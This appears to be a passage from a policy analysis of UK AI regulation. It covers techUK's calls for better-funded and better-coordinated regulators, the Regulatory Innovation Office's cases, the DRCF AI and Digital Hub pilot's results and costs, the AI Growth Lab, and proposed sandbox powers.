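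Ministers have been far more generous to the AI Security Institute, which received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers, some from leading AI companies, and the UK government credited a dedicated recruitment team with hiring them. The state can evidently attract AI experts when it pays for them and actively recruits them. However, the institute is not a regulator, and its specialists mostly study the most capable models. Lending some of them to the EHRC or the MHRA would be one way to try techUK's idea of pooled experts, but it would take them away from work that few others in government can do.

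The government also told regulators to publish new plans for enabling safe innovation and to report on them every year. In 2024 it had asked them to analyse the risks in their field and their capacity to deal with those risks. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), for example, promises clear expectations for the rail industry and no unnecessary barriers, and describes steps to help the regulator's own staff use AI safely. Annual reports would be a better test of techUK's condition if each regulator also had to state how many people it employs to oversee AI and what work it cannot do because it has too few.

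### Taxes or industry fees

techUK's requests for money have been addressed to the government. Holden looked to the Budget in 2023, and the 2024 assessment called for more funding for the regulatory system. The natural reading is that taxpayers would pay. Neither that assessment nor the 2026 response on healthcare proposed a charge on AI companies, or argued against one.

The FCA already charges the firms it supervises, while the EHRC depends on a government grant. Fees give a regulator a steadier income that can grow with its industry, and taxpayers don't have to pay for supervising profitable companies. Fees are harder to design for AI, because almost any business may use it and a flat charge would burden small firms most. They would also do little to fund the EHRC, which protects people across the economy and has no industry of its own to charge.

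A levy would fall largely on techUK's own members, so the association has an obvious reason to prefer public money, though it may also have good arguments for it. Since techUK makes its support for sector-led regulation conditional on better-funded regulators, it ought to say how much they need and whether its members would contribute.

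## The Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI and Digital Hub

techUK's second condition for sector-led regulation is coordination, because even if regulators were better funded, an AI company would be stuck if two of them gave it different answers. Two schemes launched in 2024 show how far the UK has met this condition. The RIO tries to remove obstacles that companies report, and the AI and Digital Hub gave companies a joint answer from the four DRCF regulators.

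### How techUK came to support the RIO

techUK called for a change in how regulators work in techUK's *Seven Tech Priorities for the next Government* (2024), which it published that March, before the general election. It wanted a pro-growth framework, under which regulators would help important parts of the economy to develop as well as protect consumers. It also proposed a Commercialisation of Tech Taskforce to help new technologies reach the market. A survey of 250 technology leaders accompanied the proposals. They ranked the amount of regulation among the UK's three most significant weaknesses, along with energy costs and business taxes. Even so, 36% thought the UK an easier place to do business than comparable countries, and only 22% thought it harder.

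Labour promised a Regulatory Innovation Office in its 2024 manifesto and launched it that October. In *Regulate to innovate*, techUK called the launch an important step in the right direction. It expected the office to repeat, in part and on a rolling basis, the review of digital regulation that Sir Patrick Vallance had carried out in 2023 with techUK's input.

According to techUK's *What is the Regulatory Innovation Office?*, written for its members, the RIO in June 2025 was a directorate of 20 people inside DSIT with no "superior legal powers over regulation". It could bring people together, advise on changes to rules and give regulators grants to test new approaches. Its first four fields were engineering biology, space, connected and autonomous technology, and AI and digital technology in healthcare, so they did not cover a bank's lending model or an employer's recruitment tool.

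The RIO also differs from the independent central function that techUK wanted in 2023, because it looks for rules that hold companies back rather than risks that no regulator covers. If a missing rule exposes workers to a harmful AI system, companies have little reason to report it. techUK has asked for help with both restrictive rules and gaps in regulation. In its 2024 review of regulators' plans, it warned that the UK's approach was at risk unless the government provided leadership through the central function and a group of ministers from different departments.

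### From a complaint to a rule change

techUK advised companies to bring the RIO a specific request. They should identify the obstacle, explain the technology's growth potential, say how the office could help and supply evidence. RIO officials then work with the regulator to find out where the obstacle comes from. David Willetts (2026), in *Promoting growth through regulatory reform*, described this process from his experience as the office's chair. He was giving a personal view of an office he leads, so his paper is better evidence of how the RIO works than of how well it works.

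Some obstacles come from old statutes. The Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from the pavement, and no court has decided whether delivery robots count as carriages. Others arise when a regulator interprets a broad rule strictly, as the Civil Aviation Authority did when noise complaints could put a drone trial at risk.

In a third case, a start-up had the aviation regulator's approval to fly drones that spread slug pellets over fields, but it seemed to need separate clearance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Waiting for that clearance would have cost it a year's revenue. The RIO asked HSE whether a further assessment was necessary, and HSE confirmed that it was not.

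Willetts's main AI case, ambient voice technology, was harder. This software listens to a GP's consultation with a patient and can turn it into a letter to a hospital consultant. In June 2025 NHS England encouraged its use but warned that the MHRA regulated such products as Class 1 medical devices even if they only summarised. Willetts wrote that this was "not quite the MHRA's approach". Suppliers therefore did not know when their software counted as a medical device, and so which rules applied.

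This was a coordination problem, since two public bodies had described the same rules differently. The RIO could bring them together but could not decide which was right. Willetts instead looked to the National Commission on AI in healthcare, set up in September 2025, to clarify the rules within about six months. By January 2026 he had reported no rule change, and the Commission made its recommendations only in September 2026. Meanwhile, the RIO was paying for the Care Quality Commission to use ambient voice technology in its own inspections.

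The office has achieved more in other fields. Willetts credited its work with regulators for the first permanent approval of a drone service that flies beyond the operator's sight. The RIO also gave food regulators £3 million for a sandbox, and he said they were on track to halve the five-year approval process for the most innovative foods by 2027. In healthcare AI, the achievement he listed was promoting generative AI for radiology reports, which is useful but does not change a rule.

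Willetts does not want the RIO to become a super-regulator with power to overrule the others. He argued that this would add another stage to approvals, require legislation and undermine existing regulators. He would prefer a group of ministers to send regulators letters of instruction about which risks to accept, with the RIO referring cases it could not resolve to them. This would give ministers the authority to break a deadlock, and would protect a regulator's staff if an accepted risk went wrong. But it would also bring regulation closer to the political cycle, and techUK wanted to protect the central function from that cycle.

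### What techUK asked for in 2025

*Evolving Digital Regulation for Growth and Innovation* (2025), which techUK published in May 2025, made ten recommendations, several of them about coordination. According to BusinessCloud, techUK wanted someone to map the existing rules alongside the RIO's work and identify where more sandboxes were needed. It also asked for better coordination between existing schemes, and wanted the RIO, a 20-person office with four initial fields, to take on the large task of helping to improve accountability and promote innovation across all sectors.

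techUK also proposed a Regulatory Initiatives Grid for the digital sector, modelled on one for financial services. The grid would set out regulators' main milestones over the next 24 months and show where they overlapped. A small company could then see that two regulators planned to consult on related rules in the same month, and the regulators could see it too. Of all techUK's requests, this looks the easiest to grant, because it requires regulators to share their plans but not to change their decisions.

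The government published an update on its wider regulatory reforms that October. In its response, *HMT Regulation Action Plan*, techUK said it was "extremely pleased" that ministers had committed to most of its recommendations. For example, techUK had wanted ministers to clarify what growth meant for regulators, and they promised to reform the growth duty. The Department for Business and Trade also planned short "policy sprints" to find barriers facing innovative companies, similar to the 12-month sprints that techUK wanted a commercialisation taskforce to run within the RIO.

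techUK gave credit generously on other points. It had asked regulators to make their investigations faster and more predictable and to give timely access to evidence. It counted this request as fulfilled by independent performance reviews of 16 regulators and better measurement of their performance. Such a review could recommend fairer investigations, but it gives a company under investigation no right to see the evidence. For the RIO, techUK pointed to new measures on healthcare AI and space. Its list of successes did not include the map of rules or the digital grid.

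The government had yet to carry out these commitments too. Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation to business.

### How the Hub handled a query

The AI and Digital Hub dealt with a narrower problem than the RIO. It took existing rules as they were and explained how they applied to a new product. Applicants needed an innovative product or service that used AI or digital technology and offered some public benefit. Their question also had to concern at least two of the four DRCF regulators.

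A start-up might have an app that reads customers' bank transactions and uses AI to suggest cheaper financial products. It wants to ask the FCA whether these suggestions count as regulated financial advice, and the ICO what it may do with the transaction data. Because its questions involve both regulators, the start-up could apply to the Hub.

DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) sets out the process. Staff from the regulators would first help the start-up refine its question. One regulator, perhaps the FCA in this case, would then lead the drafting, with contributions from policy and legal specialists at each regulator involved. All of these regulators had to approve the reply. The start-up would receive informal advice that did not bind the regulators, and the Hub might publish an anonymised case study for other companies.

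Joint approval made the advice more valuable to the applicant, because neither regulator could later say that it had not seen the other's answer. It also slowed the work, because the regulators had different sign-off procedures and attitudes to risk, and some were still writing the policies the advice depended on. Accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, against the Hub's target of eight weeks (56 days), although the DRCF called the advice "timely" in its conclusion.

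### What so small a pilot can show

The Hub received 30 applications in the year it ran, most of them from small or very small businesses. It gave nine applicants a full response and another 11 partial help. The other ten did not meet the criteria or dropped out for other reasons, such as failing to stay in touch. The Hub also published eight case studies.

These numbers are enough to show that four regulators can agree on joint advice, and what slows them down, but too small to show whether a permanent service would increase investment or growth. Applicants told the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, which the DRCF commissioned to evaluate the pilot, that the advice had saved them time and money and made them more confident. One company made the UK a priority market after receiving guidance. But the evidence came largely from interviews and feedback, and the DRCF's account includes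 no comparison with similar companies that had no help.

Another applicant said that if not for the Hub, it would have launched in the UK without knowing what rules applied. The Hub's help benefits the public as well as the company, since customers are safer when a supplier learns about the law before launch.

The pilot cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 applicants it helped (about £51,000 without set-up costs). Both figures overstate the likely cost of a permanent service, because the money also paid for an evaluation, a marketing campaign and procedures the regulators can reuse. The published case studies may have helped other companies too. Even so, the Hub would need to handle many more queries to be good value.

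The number of queries is hard to predict. A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million impressions on LinkedIn, but the Hub received only 30 applications. Perhaps few companies needed joint advice. But the evaluators found that some applicants did not know the rules well enough to work out what to ask, and such companies may need help most.

techUK said little about the Hub. Its 2024 review of regulators' plans mentioned the scheme as one example of joint work by the DRCF's members, but the pilot had only just begun and techUK could not judge its results. Warmer praise came at the launch of techUK's own report in May 2025. Kate Jones (2025), in *techUK pro-growth regulation report launch*, said that the Hub had saved innovators time and boosted their confidence. Jones was speaking as the DRCF's chief executive, so this was the organiser's verdict and not techUK's.

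### Advice by theme and a digital library

The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly and combining it with other services. The DRCF decided to keep offering informal advice but put more emphasis on webinars and short projects on particular themes. The successor is called the Thematic Innovation Hub. Working by theme lets regulators answer a question once for many companies, as the DRCF's members did in October 2026 with their joint statement on AI agents. But general advice may not settle how the rules apply to an unusual product.

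The evaluators also suggested separating simple queries from complex ones, which could produce faster replies, and allowing more flexibility in the eight-week limit. That flexibility would help the DRCF meet its target but would not necessarily help the companies that are waiting.

The RIO and the DRCF now work together on a digital library. In July 2025 the DRCF (2025) announced that the library would give innovators "one-stop" access to digital policy and regulation, and the RIO provided £800,000. The library could help companies that do not know enough to frame a question. It is also the closest thing to the map of rules that techUK requested, though collecting rules in one place does not show where a sandbox is needed.

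Willetts wants to use AI to analyse regulations and past decisions and give companies advice. He acknowledged that the authority of such advice is unclear. If a company followed incorrect advice from an AI tool, a regulator would have to decide whether to hold the company responsible. A library that only helps people find the rules avoids this problem but leaves the hardest questions to human advisers.

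### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would go beyond advice by running sandboxes for AI products with particular rules temporarily relaxed. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025) explained that the government had suggested two ways to run it, either as a central lab supervising trials in many sectors or as separate labs, each led by the regulator for its field.

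techUK welcomed the idea without choosing between them in its first response. The choice matters for coordination. A central lab would suit an AI product that crosses several sectors, while a medical regulator would be better placed to supervise software used on patients.

The version launched in June 2026, the advisory AI Growth Lab, was much more limited. It began with legal services and brought together three legal regulators and the ICO. According to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, the lab could help companies understand the rules and could identify unintended barriers, but legal requirements would stay the same and taking part would not amount to approval. Applications closed on 27 September, according to Bristol Law Society's *The Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026).

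In practice the new lab is close to the AI and Digital Hub, but it usefully pairs the data protection authority with the regulators of a particular profession. A company that builds an AI tool for solicitors needs both. If the government repeats this pairing in healthcare, the MHRA and the ICO could advise a company together.

### Sandbox powers and the growth duty

Relaxing rules for a trial would require the Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes the intended process. The government would identify a law that blocks an innovation and legislate to create a sandbox. Companies would then apply, agree safeguards and test their products, including on real customers. If the evidence showed the new approach was safe and effective, ministers could make the change permanent through further legislation.

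The new powers would help with pavement robots, where the obstacle may well be an Act of 1835. They would have helped much less with ambient voice technology in 2025, because suppliers first needed public bodies to agree on what the existing rules meant. Many of the RIO's other cases were also about how to interpret rules or about duplicated procedures. The powers would therefore add to the RIO's work without replacing it.

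techUK (2026) supported the sandbox powers but warned that not all previous sandboxes had been useful. It wanted clear eligibility criteria, serious involvement by regulators and a real route from a successful trial to a permanent rule. The last of these is the most important for investors. A company that may sell its product for only a year, with no idea what happens next, will struggle to raise money to expand.

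The main objection is the risk to people on whom companies test their products. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, told the government that it should never relax the principles of data protection or laws protecting consumer safety, equality, workers or human rights. It preferred helping companies understand existing rules, and warned of "risk washing". The government has promised to maintain standards and to pause or stop trials if risks emerge. This is somewhat reassuring, but stopping a trial does not undo the harm to someone a faulty medical tool has already misdiagnosed.

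Ministers could meet much of this objection by writing the protected laws into the bill. Doing so would reduce what a sandbox could offer AI companies, since data protection and equality law govern many uses of AI. Companies could still test changes to approval procedures and sector rules. techUK also wants sandboxes that do not compromise strong consumer protection.

Besides strengthening the growth duty, the bill would let ministers issue "strategic steers" to regulators. Willetts thought the existing duty had done little to change many regulators' behaviour. techUK feared that the new one might become another reporting requirement without changing regulators' culture. The examples named when ministers announced the bill included Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s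 growth agenda*. techUK's members mostly deal with other regulators on AI. A duty to consider growth also would not make two regulators agree unless ministers gave both the same instruction.

Companies cannot yet use the sandbox powers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the powers would be ready to deploy in 2027. Its examples of possible uses are innovative treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous ships. It does not mention the AI Growth Lab, which the government's guidance had listed among the intended uses two months earlier.
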